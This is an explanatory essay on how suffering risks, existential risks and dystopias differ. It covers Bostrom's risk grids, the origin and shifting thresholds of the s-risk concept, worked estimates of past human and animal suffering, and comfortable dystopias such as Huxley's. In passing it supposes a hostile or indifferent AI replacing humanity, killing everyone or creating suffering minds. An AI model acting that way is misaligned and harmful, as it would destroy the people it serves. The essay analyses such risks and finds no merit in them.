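# Suffering risks, existential risks and dystopias: how the three concepts differ and where they overlap

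## What the three terms mean and where they came from

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A dystopia is a society in which life is gravely bad or unfree for most of its members. The first two terms come from a small philosophical literature on the long-term future that began in the early 2000s. "Dystopia" is a much older term, used in the study of literature and political thought.

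A global dictatorship that nobody will ever overthrow may fit all three terms, but for different reasons. Most people would call it a dystopia. *Existential risk*, an encyclopaedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, gives human extinction and "permanent global totalitarianism" as examples of what an existential risk threatens. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) lists a malevolent totalitarian dictator among the common s-risk scenarios. The word "dystopia" describes how the regime's subjects live. Whether the regime is an existential catastrophe depends on how the whole future under it compares with the future humanity would otherwise have had. It is a suffering catastrophe only if the total amount of suffering is enormous. A regime that kept ten billion well-fed people under guard for ever might be a dystopia and an existential catastrophe but not a suffering catastrophe.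 One that tortured its subjects for twenty years and then collapsed would probably be only a dystopia.

### Existential risk and the grid

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part of the definition covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they might have achieved, so it can include tyrannies.

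Bostrom reached the definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity, which he later renamed severity, is how badly the outcome would affect each member of that group. In 2002 he graded intensity as either "endurable", meaning that victims can recover from the harm or find ways of coping with it, or "terminal", meaning that it annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly. The two dimensions form a grid of six cells. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and a fatal car crash is a personal, terminal one. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom marked the remaining cell, global and terminal, with an X and called the risks in it existential.

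Bostrom uses "terminal" for some harms that don't kill. A lifetime prison sentence is terminal for the prisoner, and permanent enslavement is another of his examples. He classes a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as an endurable global risk because humanity could eventually recover from it, though he adds that it would be extremely horrible, and possibly terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups. World tyranny was thus part of the discussion from the start, and its place in the grid depended on how long it would last.

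The six-cell grid has a flaw in how it handles ageing. Ageing affects everyone alive and ends in death, so it looks both global and terminal, but it does not endanger humanity's future because new people keep being born. A revised grid in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, fixed this. According to Torres (2015) in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, the revised version required an existential risk to affect all the generations that could still come to exist.

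The fullest version is that of Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It has five grades of scope and three of severity: imperceptible, endurable and "crushing", the last meaning death or a permanent and drastic reduction in the quality of life. His imperceptible harms are trifles, such as the loss of one hair. For the two graver columns he gives these examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Crushing |
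|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational (numerous generations) | A dark age | Ageing |
| Pan-generational (all or almost all future generations) | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risks |

Bostrom's 2002 grid classes the temporary tyranny as endurable, because "terminal" implied permanence and a ten-year Reich would end. His newer grid classes it as crushing for the people who live under it, but it is still not existential, because later generations escape it. Bostrom now accounts for duration mostly through scope, by counting future people among those affected. Anyone who reads "scope" as the number of people alive at one time will therefore misplace half the examples.

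### How the s-risk concept arose

Bostrom put two more labels in brackets at the far ends of his axes, "cosmic" scope and "hellish" severity, which he explained in a note and then set aside. A risk of cosmic scope would destroy the whole reachable universe's potential to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. Hellish severity referred to states of being that are much worse than death or non-existence, according to some theories of value.

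By then Brian Tomasik, an essayist concerned chiefly with reducing suffering, had been writing about vast future suffering for more than a year. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, concluded that the spread of humanity into space would more likely raise than lower the total amount of suffering. Settlers might carry wild animals, most of which die young and painfully, to other planets. Scientists with immense computing power might run simulations whose inhabitants can feel. Useful software might resemble the brain's pain mechanisms closely enough to suffer, and people might keep running it for profit. He reasoned that life on a planet's surface catches only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that harnessed more could run vastly more minds, and total suffering would rise unless very few of them suffered. In the essay, which he revised until 2019,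 he put the chance that colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70 per cent. This is his personal estimate, and much of it depends on whether digital minds (computer-based beings that might be able to feel) are possible. It also leaves out happiness, so a reader who thinks that happiness can make up for suffering could accept the figure and still favour colonisation.

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made the separate term, and the case for having one, prominent in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), although they credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term. They call Bostrom's definition "unfortunate" because it lumps events that lead to vast suffering together with those that lead to extinction or to a failure of humanity's potential. An empty universe and a universe full of torment both count as existential catastrophes,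 and on many value systems the second is far worse. They also object that writers often said "existential risk" when they meant extinction, which ignored the possibility that humanity could survive and still have a bad future. Extinction could also lead to vast suffering if a hostile or indifferent AI replaced humanity and created suffering minds in great numbers.

The chapter *Endgame Philosophy* in *Calamity Theory*, a book on the philosophy of existential risk, makes nearly the opposite complaint to Althaus and Gloor's objection that Bostrom's category is too coarse. It argues that the category is too narrow because it excludes global disasters that cause mass suffering without leading to extinction. This overlooks that Bostrom's definition also includes disasters that irreversibly cripple humanity, whether or not anyone dies. The criticism does apply to temporary atrocities, however.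 Bostrom wrote that the worst catastrophes in history, including the two world wars, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. Both complaints are objections to how Bostrom classifies disasters by their effect on humanity's future and counts suffering only insofar as it affects that future.

Max Daniel placed the new concept on the old grid in a talk he published as the *S-risks* (2017) of the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk). He extended the grid to the right of "crushing" to include fates worse for a person than a fatal car crash, such as torture for the rest of one's life with no chance of escape. His real-life example was the hen in a battery cage, whose life many people think is so bad that it would be better not to bring her into existence. He also extended the grid upwards to include outcomes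 that threaten all sentient life in the universe, not only future generations of humans or their successors. S-risks occupy the corner where the two extensions meet. He defined them as risks of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", far more than the Earth has seen in its whole history, though other authors set the threshold differently.

Daniel illustrated the role of scope with an episode of the TV series *Black Mirror*. A technician wants a digital copy of a woman named Greta to work as a household servant, and he breaks her will by speeding up her time, so that she endures months of solitary confinement in a few seconds of his. Her treatment is hellish but is not an s-risk because she is only one person, whereas the same treatment of an enormous number of copies would be. Daniel also noted that the technician acts because he wants an obedient servant, not out of sadism, and that suffering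 on a huge scale could come about in the same way.

Daniel used cosmic scope in a slightly different sense from Bostrom, to describe a universe in which a great many minds suffer rather than one that could no longer produce minds. The extended grid places s-risks in the extreme corner of the existential region, which implies that every s-risk is an existential risk. Daniel went on to qualify this implication, which holds only on some views of what humanity's potential is.

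### Dystopia

The word "dystopia" has a different origin. John Stuart Mill, speaking in the House of Commons in 1868, called his opponents "dys-topians" because, he said, a utopian scheme is too good to be practicable and theirs was too bad. In utopian studies, which deals with imagined societies, scholars usually start with Lyman Tower Sargent's definition. He defines a dystopia as a non-existent society that an author describes in considerable detail and means readers of the time to see as considerably worse than their own. People who speak of real or future dystopias drop the requirement that the society be fictional but keep the comparison. Gregory Claeys, in *Dystopia: A Natural History*, divides dystopias into political, environmental and technological ones. Most readers think first of the political kind, with its despotic state.

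That familiar picture combines several things that can occur separately. Tyranny concerns who holds power and whether anyone can check or remove them. Surveillance is a means of rule, but tyrants can do without it, and an elected government can also watch its citizens closely. Loss of freedom concerns what people may do, say or believe, and custom or religion can take that freedom away without a dictator. Misery concerns how people experience their lives. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has all four, which may be why it has become the model of a dystopia.

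A society does not have to be large or long-lasting to be called a dystopia. The Republic of Gilead in Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* is considered one, even though it holds only part of North America and the book closes with a conference of historians held long after its fall. This is why the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "unrecoverable" dystopia for the kind that would amount to an existential catastrophe.

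Writers on s-risks use "dystopia" more loosely. Althaus and Gloor write of averting "future dystopias" when their subject is vast suffering, and *Omelas and Space Colonization*, an essay on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, calls futures filled with suffering "dystopic outcomes". The word doesn't fit some of Tomasik's own scenarios, such as a planet stocked with starving animals, which may hold a terrible amount of suffering but is not a society.

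### Risks, catastrophes and global catastrophes

A dystopia is a state of affairs, whereas an existential risk is the possibility of one. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (2020), a guide to the vocabulary by Michael Aird, criticises the use of "existential risk" for both the possibility and the event. Ord's definitions separate the two: an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is a risk that threatens this. Confusing them can change what a number means. Aird cites a paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie which assumes that each pandemic of a certain origin has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this means that only one such pandemic in ten thousand would carry any danger of extinction, which is implausible, since surely every global pandemic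 carries some. Millett and Snyder-Beattie presumably meant that one in ten thousand would cause the catastrophe itself. The s-risk literature is inconsistent in the same way. Baumann's FAQ describes s-risks in one place as risks of events and in another as the events themselves. "Suffering catastrophe" is a clearer name for the outcome.

A risk can exist even when no catastrophe was possible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people at the time could not be sure and had to act on what they knew.

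Existential risk is also narrower than *global catastrophic risk*, a term that Bostrom and Ćirković use loosely for any risk of serious global damage to human well-being. Baum (2009), in a review of their book, gives their threshold as roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damage. Other thresholds are far higher, up to the death of a quarter of humanity, but even that could leave the survivors able to rebuild. A ten-year world tyranny would be a global catastrophe on any reasonable count, but not an existential one if humanity recovers. The term also covers only harm to humans, so it excludes the suffering of animals or digital minds, however great.

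### The four tests

Whether a future falls under one of the three concepts depends on its scale, severity and permanence, and on the standard of value used to judge it.

The three concepts have different requirements for scale and severity. A suffering catastrophe must involve an astronomical amount of suffering, and on Daniel's definition that suffering must also be severe. An existential catastrophe must affect nearly all future generations, but its severity depends on what they lose, so even a painless extinction fully qualifies. A society of any size is a dystopia if life is gravely bad or unfree for most of its members.

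Of the three concepts, only existential risk requires permanence by definition. Bostrom suggests that a regime could become permanent if ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation of its subjects made its overthrow impossible. A suffering catastrophe can end, but the longer it lasts, the more suffering it causes. In Daniel's toy example, engineers ensure that a superintelligent AI shuts down after a thousand years. This would do little to prevent extinction, since the AI could kill everyone long before then, but it would prevent a long-lasting s-risk.

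The standard of value is the hardest of the four to apply, because "potential" means little until someone says what is worth achieving. Bostrom's 2013 definition refers to the potential for "desirable" development, and he grants that how serious a risk is depends on an evaluation. He compares existential risk with democracy, since it takes no moral judgement to see that a black hole is not a democracy, but classifying some states does require one. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys rival ways of making the idea precise, including loss of potential and loss of expected value, which need not agree in every case.

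Bostrom classified extinction differently in his two papers. In 2002 he wrote that if it really were better not to exist, human extinction should not count as an existential disaster. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if some theories of value would regard it as relatively benign, and said that an existential catastrophe need not, by definition, be bad all things considered. For a pessimist who thinks that human life does more harm than good, premature human extinction would therefore be an existential catastrophe under the 2013 definition but not the 2002 one.

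## How much suffering counts as astronomical

Most real and imagined dystopias, however cruel, are too small to be suffering catastrophes. A dictatorship that ruled 100 million people for fifty years would cover five billion years of human life, well under one per cent of all the human life lived so far. A larger and longer regime might qualify, depending on how much suffering is required, and writers on s-risks have used two different thresholds.

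### Two thresholds

The older threshold is absolute and requires suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. Althaus and Gloor used it in the first version of their essay. Daniel also used it in his talk, but added that the suffering must be severe. The discussion site LessWrong still gives a definition of this kind on its reference page *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*.

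The newer threshold is relative to expected future suffering. In the current text of their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, last edited in August 2019, Althaus and Gloor define s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. They count only "action-relevant" suffering. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni (2023) explains that the expected amount is a probability-weighted average over all the ways the future might go, and that suffering is action-relevant if intelligent life from Earth may have some control over it. This excludes suffering on planets that nobody from Earth can ever reach and suffering that has already happened.

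The expected amount of suffering, an average weighted by probability, can be far higher than the amount in the most likely future. If there is a 99 per cent chance that the future contains 100 units of suffering and a 1 per cent chance that it contains a million, the expected amount is about 10,000 units, roughly a hundred times the most likely amount.

Both thresholds are still in use, sometimes in the same document. The page on which the Foundational Research Institute published Daniel's talk now opens with the relative definition, while the talk itself keeps the absolute one from 2017. Baumann gives the relative definition in the first answer of his FAQ and the absolute one where he compares s-risks with existential risks. A third standard appears in *Question about terminology for lesser x-risks and s-risks*, an online exchange in which someone who has done research on reducing s-risks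 says they have no perfectly clear definition of them. This researcher generally uses the term for suffering that is astronomical in scale and also great enough to make the value of the future negative. A future with a great deal of misery would therefore not count as an s-risk if it also contained enough happiness to outweigh the misery.

None of these authors gives a number for the threshold. They don't say how many times the suffering of the past would count as "vastly" more, or what share of expected suffering would count as "significant".

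### Why the definition changed

A large enough civilisation would cross the absolute threshold almost regardless of what life there was like. Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-term future, raised this problem in an online discussion called *Longtermism which doesn't care about extinction*. He imagined a near-utopian intergalactic civilisation in which one person in 100 billion gets a headache each year. Under the definition Althaus and Gloor then used, that future and one in which everybody is tortured all the time are both s-risks.

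Rough arithmetic supports him. If the civilisation filled 10²⁰ star systems, a figure Shulman uses, with ten billion people in each, and a headache lasted four hours, its people would spend about 5 × 10¹⁵ person-years with a headache every year. That is more than a thousand times the total years all humans have lived so far. Daniel's condition that the suffering be severe would exclude headaches, but it doesn't solve the problem. If the same tiny fraction of people suffered a year of agony instead, the civilisation would meet Daniel's test too, although its inhabitants would be far safer from agony than anyone alive today.

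Shulman also pointed out that the definition of s-risk doesn't match Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which requires a loss to be drastic relative to humanity's whole potential. If existential risk were defined like s-risk, he argued, any loss of more value than the Earth has ever contained would qualify, even the loss of one star system out of 10²⁰ through a few minutes' delay in settling space. He called such losses "nano-x-risks" and thought they shouldn't be grouped with extinction. He wanted researchers who worry about near-worst-case futures to find another word or definition, so that they could at least say that people broadly agree an s-risk would be bad.

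Gloor has since given two reasons for adopting the relative threshold. First, the old definition could count a galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches as an s-risk, and calling it one suggests that somebody ought to prevent that whole future. The researchers never meant this, but many readers told them over the years that they found it off-putting. Second, if the term covers outcomes that even a person devoted to reducing suffering would have no practical reason to work on, readers may conclude that s-risks in general don't matter much. The relative threshold excludes those cases. Gloor grants that an s-risk in the new sense could still be negligible in practice, for instance if it is extremely unlikely or nobody can find a way to prevent it.

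One participant in the discussion with Shulman defended the older usage on other grounds. Some people who work on s-risks hold that the worst suffering has *lexical* priority, meaning that no amount of milder suffering can outweigh it. On this view, no number of headaches would add up to an s-risk. Shulman replied that anyone with this view would still care far more about a future in which one being in a hundred or a thousand is being tortured than about one in which torture is extremely rare, but that the absolute threshold puts both futures in the same class.

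### A tyranny set against the human past

The total suffering in an outcome is the number of beings multiplied by how long they suffer and by how intensely they suffer on average. If a world tyranny ruled ten billion people for 1,000 years, the first two factors would multiply to 10¹³ (ten trillion) person-years.

The human past is harder to measure. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* (2022) estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. The bureau's demographers started with two people in 190,000 BCE, assumed steady growth between a handful of dates with rough population figures, and applied a birth rate to each period: 80 births a year per 1,000 people until 1 CE, 60 until 1750, and lower rates after that. They think life expectancy at birth was only about ten years for most of human history. Nearly half of the 117 billion were born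 before 1 CE, but those born later lived longer, so a reasonable average lifespan for the whole group is about 25 years, which gives roughly 3 × 10¹² person-years.

Other methods give somewhat lower totals. Multiplying the population in each of PRB's periods by the length of the period gives about 2 × 10¹² person-years. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The funnel of human experience* (2018) gives 1.65 × 10¹², and *A timeline of human experience* divides history into ten equal blocks of 170 billion person-years, for a total of 1.7 × 10¹². The number of births is also disputed. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* says that 117 billion is far too small, and PRB's demographers concede that their method may undercount the early population. Even so, another 100 billion births in prehistory, at ten years of life each, would add only 10¹² person-years.

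The tyranny would therefore contain roughly three to six times as many person-years as the whole human past. If its subjects suffered about as much, on average, as people in the past did, few readers would say that the total vastly exceeded all previous suffering. If they suffered ten times as much, the total would be thirty to sixty times all previous suffering, which could arguably count as vastly more. But even setting aside the problem of measuring intensity, ten times is a lot to assume, because in the populations that PRB describes, a large share of children died very young, and the survivors lived with disease and hunger and without effective medicine.

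A dystopia can reach astronomical suffering more easily by lasting longer than by being crueler. If the same regime lasted a million years, its subjects would live a total of 10¹⁶ person-years, more than three thousand times as many as all humans have lived so far. If only humans count, that would pass the absolute threshold even if its subjects suffered no more than their ancestors did.

### Great severity, small scope

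Even extreme cruelty to a few victims does not amount to astronomical suffering. Daniel remarks that the *Black Mirror* story of Greta "wasn't an s-risk". If her solitary confinement lasts six months, or half a person-year, she would have to suffer about six trillion times as intensely as the average person in history to match the total suffering of past humanity, which is beyond any plausible scale of intensity.

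Her case complicates the second factor because the time that matters is the time the victim experiences. If six months pass for Greta in five seconds of the technician's time, her mind is running about three million times faster than his. One such device left running for a year would produce about three million years of solitary confinement. A million devices, a small number for a household product, would produce about as many person-years as all of human history. If digital minds can feel, which is unsettled, a society could create that many person-years of suffering in a year without any increase in its human population.

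### Counting animals

The comparison has so far included only humans, but the absolute threshold refers to *all* suffering that has occurred on Earth. Daniel almost certainly meant to include animals, since his own real-life example of severe suffering was a battery hen. Including them makes the total amount of past suffering enormously larger.

In Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there?*, Tomasik estimates how many animals are alive at any one time, but warns that his figures are amateur ones. He puts birds at 1 to 4 × 10¹¹, mammals at 10¹¹ to 10¹², and reptiles and amphibians at 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ each. Fish, at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ or more, outnumber all the others on most combinations of these figures. Wild vertebrates have existed for about 500 million years. On the crude assumption that their average numbers were similar to today's, they have lived between 5 × 10²¹ and 5 × 10²³ animal-years.

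The total would be lower if only mammals suffer in a way that matters. According to *The global biomass of wild mammals*, a summary of recent estimates, there are about 56 billion wild bats, which make up two thirds of all wild mammals. That implies some 84 billion wild mammals, slightly below Tomasik's range. Mammals have existed for roughly 200 million years, so the same crude assumption gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ animal-years.

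| Past life | Years lived | Tyranny of 1,000 years (10¹³) | Tyranny of a million years (10¹⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3 × 10¹² | About 3 times larger | About 3,000 times larger |
| Wild mammals | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 million times smaller | 1,700 times smaller |
| Wild vertebrates, low estimate | 5 × 10²¹ | 500 million times smaller | 500,000 times smaller |
| Wild vertebrates, high estimate | 5 × 10²³ | 50 billion times smaller | 50 million times smaller |

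The table counts a year of a fish's life and a year of a prisoner's life equally, which almost nobody believes, so its ratios are best read as break-even points. The million-year tyranny equals the past suffering of wild mammals if an average year of a mammal's life contains 1/1,700 as much suffering as a year under the regime. It equals the past suffering of all vertebrates, on the low estimate, if the fraction for an average vertebrate is 1/500,000. These fractions would have to be much smaller for the tyranny to vastly exceed past animal suffering.

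Philosophers have not agreed on such weights. Greaves cites several who hold that humans have a significantly higher capacity for well-being than individuals of most other species, but this could mean ten times higher or a million times higher. A species with a high capacity for well-being also does not necessarily have an equally high capacity for pain. The weights depend partly on how bad wild animals' lives are, and opinions on that also differ widely.

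Giving moderate weight to animal suffering is enough to exclude every human tyranny confined to Earth from counting as astronomical. If a year of an average vertebrate's life contains a thousandth of the suffering in a person's year under the regime, then on the low estimate of animal numbers, the tyranny would have to last 500 million years to match past vertebrate suffering. Giving weight to invertebrates would make the required time longer still, because Tomasik's figures for earthworms and for dust mites each run up to 10¹⁷, a hundred times his upper figure for fish.

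Writers on s-risks do not always keep to one way of counting. DiGiovanni calls the rise of factory farming a discrete event that plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in history. People have killed at least ten billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and the yearly total had reached about 70 billion by 2020. But Tomasik estimates that 24 billion livestock are alive at any one time, so the past half-century of farming amounts to at most about 10¹² animal-years. That is comparable to the total years humans have lived, and less than a billionth of the total for vertebrates. DiGiovanni's claim can be true only if the average wild animal suffers very little, or counts for very little, compared with a farmed one. Someone who accepts this could also accept that a long human tyranny passes the absolute threshold, but either claim is hard to accept for anyone who thinks,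 as Tomasik does, that wild animals suffer on a huge scale.

### The same tyranny under two forecasts

The relative threshold compares the tyranny only with suffering still to come, so applying it requires a forecast rather than an estimate of how fish lived in the distant past.

The first forecast is a short future on Earth. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed that humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out each year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that this leaves barely a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. If the annual risk stays constant, humanity has 1,000 years left on average. If the population also stays at ten billion and nobody settles space, the expected future contains 10¹³ person-years, the same number as the tyranny. If the regime's subjects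 suffer five times as much as people otherwise would, the tyranny contains about five times as much suffering as the whole expected human future, which makes it clearly significant under this forecast.

Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that humanity settles the 10²⁰ star systems of Shulman's example, with ten billion people in each and one person in a million as wretched as the tyranny's subjects. Over 1,000 years the whole population would live 10³³ person-years, so the expected suffering is equivalent to 10²⁵ person-years under the tyranny. A regime on Earth with 10¹³ person-years of such suffering contributes one part in a trillion, and even the million-year version contributes only one part in a billion. Neither is significant in any ordinary sense, unless the regime spreads beyond Earth. The same tyranny is therefore an s-risk under the first forecast but not under the second.

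The forecast in which humanity settles space matters more, because expected suffering is an average across possible futures and the larger future dominates it. Under the same assumptions about population and misery, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settlement would reduce the thousand-year tyranny to about 1 per cent of expected suffering. Only someone almost completely certain that humanity will never leave Earth would reach the same conclusion as under the first forecast. Most people who write about s-risks are far less certain than that, so a tyranny limited to one planet is probably too small to meet their own definition.

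Humans will have partial control over the wild animals that live while humans are around, so those animals' future suffering is action-relevant. Over 1,000 years, a population of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ vertebrates would live 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ animal-years. If each of those years contains a thousandth of the suffering of a year under the tyranny, the regime's share of expected suffering on Earth falls to between about 1 and 50 per cent, even if humans never settle space.

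One of Althaus and Gloor's examples of an s-risk may also not meet the relative threshold. In it, an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. When Shulman quoted the passage, it accompanied the absolute definition, which the example clearly meets. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay now gives the relative definition instead but keeps the example unchanged. If there were even a 1 per cent chance of a future in which all 10³⁵ beings were miserable, the expected number of miserable beings would be at least 10³³, and 10²⁵ is a hundred-millionth of that.

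### Whether a definition should depend on forecasts

A relative threshold makes a regime's classification depend on the prospects for space travel, which is odd. If engineers showed that interstellar travel is much easier than anyone had thought, the threshold would rise, and a world tyranny that had counted as an s-risk might no longer count as one, although its victims would suffer exactly as before. Two people could also agree on every fact about the regime but disagree about whether it is an s-risk, because they have different views about space travel.

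The threshold can fall as well as rise. If people had good reason to expect extinction within fifty years, very little future suffering would remain, and an ordinary war could account for a significant share of it. Gloor's own explanation of the definition avoids this result by requiring the suffering to be both astronomical, for which he suggests more than has existed on Earth so far, and significant compared with other expected suffering. That is sensible, but it brings back the comparison with the past and the question of how much animals count. With moderate weights for animals, the thousand-year tyranny fails the first requirement under either forecast.

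The relative threshold is also difficult to apply because it judges events one at a time. DiGiovanni notes that the case for focusing on s-risks assumes that a fairly small set of factors will cause a large share of future suffering. He compares the opposite situation to mental illness. If most mental illnesses have no single root cause, someone who wants to improve mental health may have to choose among many separate treatments. Similarly, if future suffering came from a trillion unrelated causes, each might be too small relative to the total to be an s-risk, however large the total was. Whether an s-risk had occurred would then depend on what counts as one event. Tyranny across a trillion planets would be an s-risk if a single empire ruled them all, but might not be if each planet had its own separate tyranny.

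The reply to these objections is that researchers adopted the relative definition to help them decide what to work on. For that purpose, comparing a danger with what is at stake is more useful than comparing it with the past. Someone who can reduce either of two dangers needs to know which one accounts for more of the suffering that is still preventable, and the number of fish that lived in the Devonian period has no bearing on that choice. Existential risk depends on forecasts in much the same way. On one definition that Greaves discusses, a catastrophe is existential if it destroys a large part of the future's expected value, so the size of the loss depends on how much value was expected. She notes that only humanity has a realistic prospect of settling other parts of the universe, which is one reason its extinction would plausibly destroy far more expected value than the extinction of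 another species.

The reply succeeds for its stated purpose, but it is a weaker defence of using the same test to describe outcomes. A historian or a subject of the regime may want to know how much suffering a tyranny contains, and the chance of something worse in another galaxy is irrelevant to that question. The absolute threshold is therefore more stable for sorting possible futures, provided that whoever applies it states which animals count and how much each counts.

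## Dystopias without severe suffering

A dystopia may also fall short of a suffering catastrophe because its people do not suffer severely. A government can deceive its subjects, take away their choices and stunt their minds while keeping them comfortable. A trillion such societies would multiply these losses a trillion times, but if nobody in them suffers, the total suffering is still zero.

### Huxley's world and Orwell's

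Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is the standard example. The World State's technicians grow citizens in bottles and sort them into castes, from the Alphas, who do the intellectual work, to the Epsilons, whose brains they stunt before birth by restricting oxygen. Recordings that play while children sleep teach them to be glad of their caste. Adults have easy work, plenty of sex and entertainment, and soma, a drug that lifts the mood and leaves no hangover. They stay youthful until about sixty and then die quickly. They have no families, serious art or free science, and hardly any of them could imagine wanting these things. John, an outsider raised on a reservation, tells one of the World Controllers that he claims "the right to be unhappy". When the Controller points out that this includes disease, hunger and constant fear of tomorrow, John accepts them all.

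Huxley's world does contain some pain. Nurses give babies electric shocks to make them hate books and flowers, and John eventually hangs himself. But the shocks are brief, and people as unhappy as John are rare.

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) describes a regime that hurts people on purpose. Its ruling Party watches its members through screens they can't turn off, keeps them cold and badly fed, and tortures those who doubt it. The interrogator O'Brien tells his victim, Winston Smith, that "the object of torture is torture". Because the Party tortures as an end in itself, it has no reason to stop once it is secure. The web page for Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, a book on s-risks, opens by mentioning Orwell's novel, which is a better introduction to s-risks than Huxley's would have been.

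Even in Orwell's novel, extreme suffering is concentrated in a minority. About 85 per cent of the population are "proles", whom the Party works hard, keeps poor and otherwise mostly ignores. They drink, quarrel and play the lottery, and few of them are tortured. A reader might even rank Huxley's society below Orwell's on freedom of thought, since Winston at least knows for a while what the Party has taken from him, but could not do so on suffering.

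### A society with nobody in it

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an extreme hypothetical case of a future without suffering. A technologically advanced society contains structures more intricate than anything on Earth today, but no being in it is conscious or has a welfare that matters morally. Bostrom calls it "a Disneyland without children". Competition could produce such a society. If people could copy and edit minds like software, employers would favour the versions that did the most work for the least computing power. Leisure, play and perhaps consciousness itself might turn out to use computing power without making minds more productive, and minds without them would then outcompete minds that had them. This could happen without anyone intending it, and each step might look like an improvement in efficiency.

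It is doubtful that the result is a dystopia, since no one there experiences anything. It is clearly not a suffering catastrophe, since a society without feeling contains no suffering, however large it is.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that the society lacks consciousness, which an observer might be unable to check. In the talk that the Foundational Research Institute published, Daniel worried that the first artificial beings able to feel might be "voiceless", or unable to communicate in language, and that their makers might cause them to suffer in great numbers without noticing. A civilisation with such beings might look exactly like Bostrom's from the outside.

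### What the inhabitants lose

What is wrong with a comfortable dystopia depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in sorting the answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. Winston's life goes badly according to all three, because he is in agony, his strongest desires are frustrated, and he loses his love, his integrity and finally his grip on the truth. The theories differ on whether the lives of Huxley's citizens go well.

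According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. By that standard, the citizens of the World State live well, probably better than most people who have ever lived. A hedonist can still object that they might have been happier in a freer world, or can follow John Stuart Mill, who held that the pleasures of the intellect are worth more than those of the body. But Mill's view is hard to reconcile with hedonism, because if two pleasures feel equally good and one is still better, something other than the feeling must make it better.

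Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument against hedonism. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked readers whether they would spend their lives attached to a machine that gave them any experiences they liked and made them believe it was all real. Many people would refuse, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels, though they may simply dislike change. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, a large share preferred to stay. The citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World* grew up in their society, so they may prefer to stay in it for the same reason.

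On a desire theory, a person's life goes well if they get what they want. The World State does well by this test too, because it creates its citizens' desires along with the means of satisfying them. Most desire theorists find this suspicious, and some reply that what counts is what a person would want if fully informed and free of manipulation. An Alpha who learned some history might well want something other than soma. An Epsilon is a harder case, because technicians have damaged his brain so badly that he could not understand the information. An Epsilon with a repaired brain would be so different that it isn't obvious why his wishes should settle what is good for the actual Epsilon.

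Objective-list theories provide the most direct criticism of Huxley's society. On these theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, usually including knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy. Huxley's citizens have little of any of these. A weakness of the theories is that someone has to decide what belongs on the list, and the Controller could ask John by what authority he tells contented people that they are badly off.

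Hedonism implies that nothing in Bostrom's empty society is good or bad for anyone. Under a desire theory, a machine without feelings might have desires, if wanting something only means acting to bring it about. The society could then be full of satisfied desires, or of frustrated ones. But most people would not consider a thermostat badly off when it fails to reach its set temperature, which suggests that desires matter for welfare only in beings that can feel. Objective-list theorists must similarly decide whether a proof is an achievement if no conscious being ever understands it.

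### Missing goods and positive harm

The theories differ on how much people lose in a comfortable dystopia, but s-risks are defined by suffering rather than loss. A contented citizen who will never read a book lacks something good, while a prisoner under torture endures something bad in itself. Daniel relied on this distinction when he separated outcomes that remove everything valuable, such as extinction, from those that also bring "disvalue", by which he meant features that people want to avoid no matter what.

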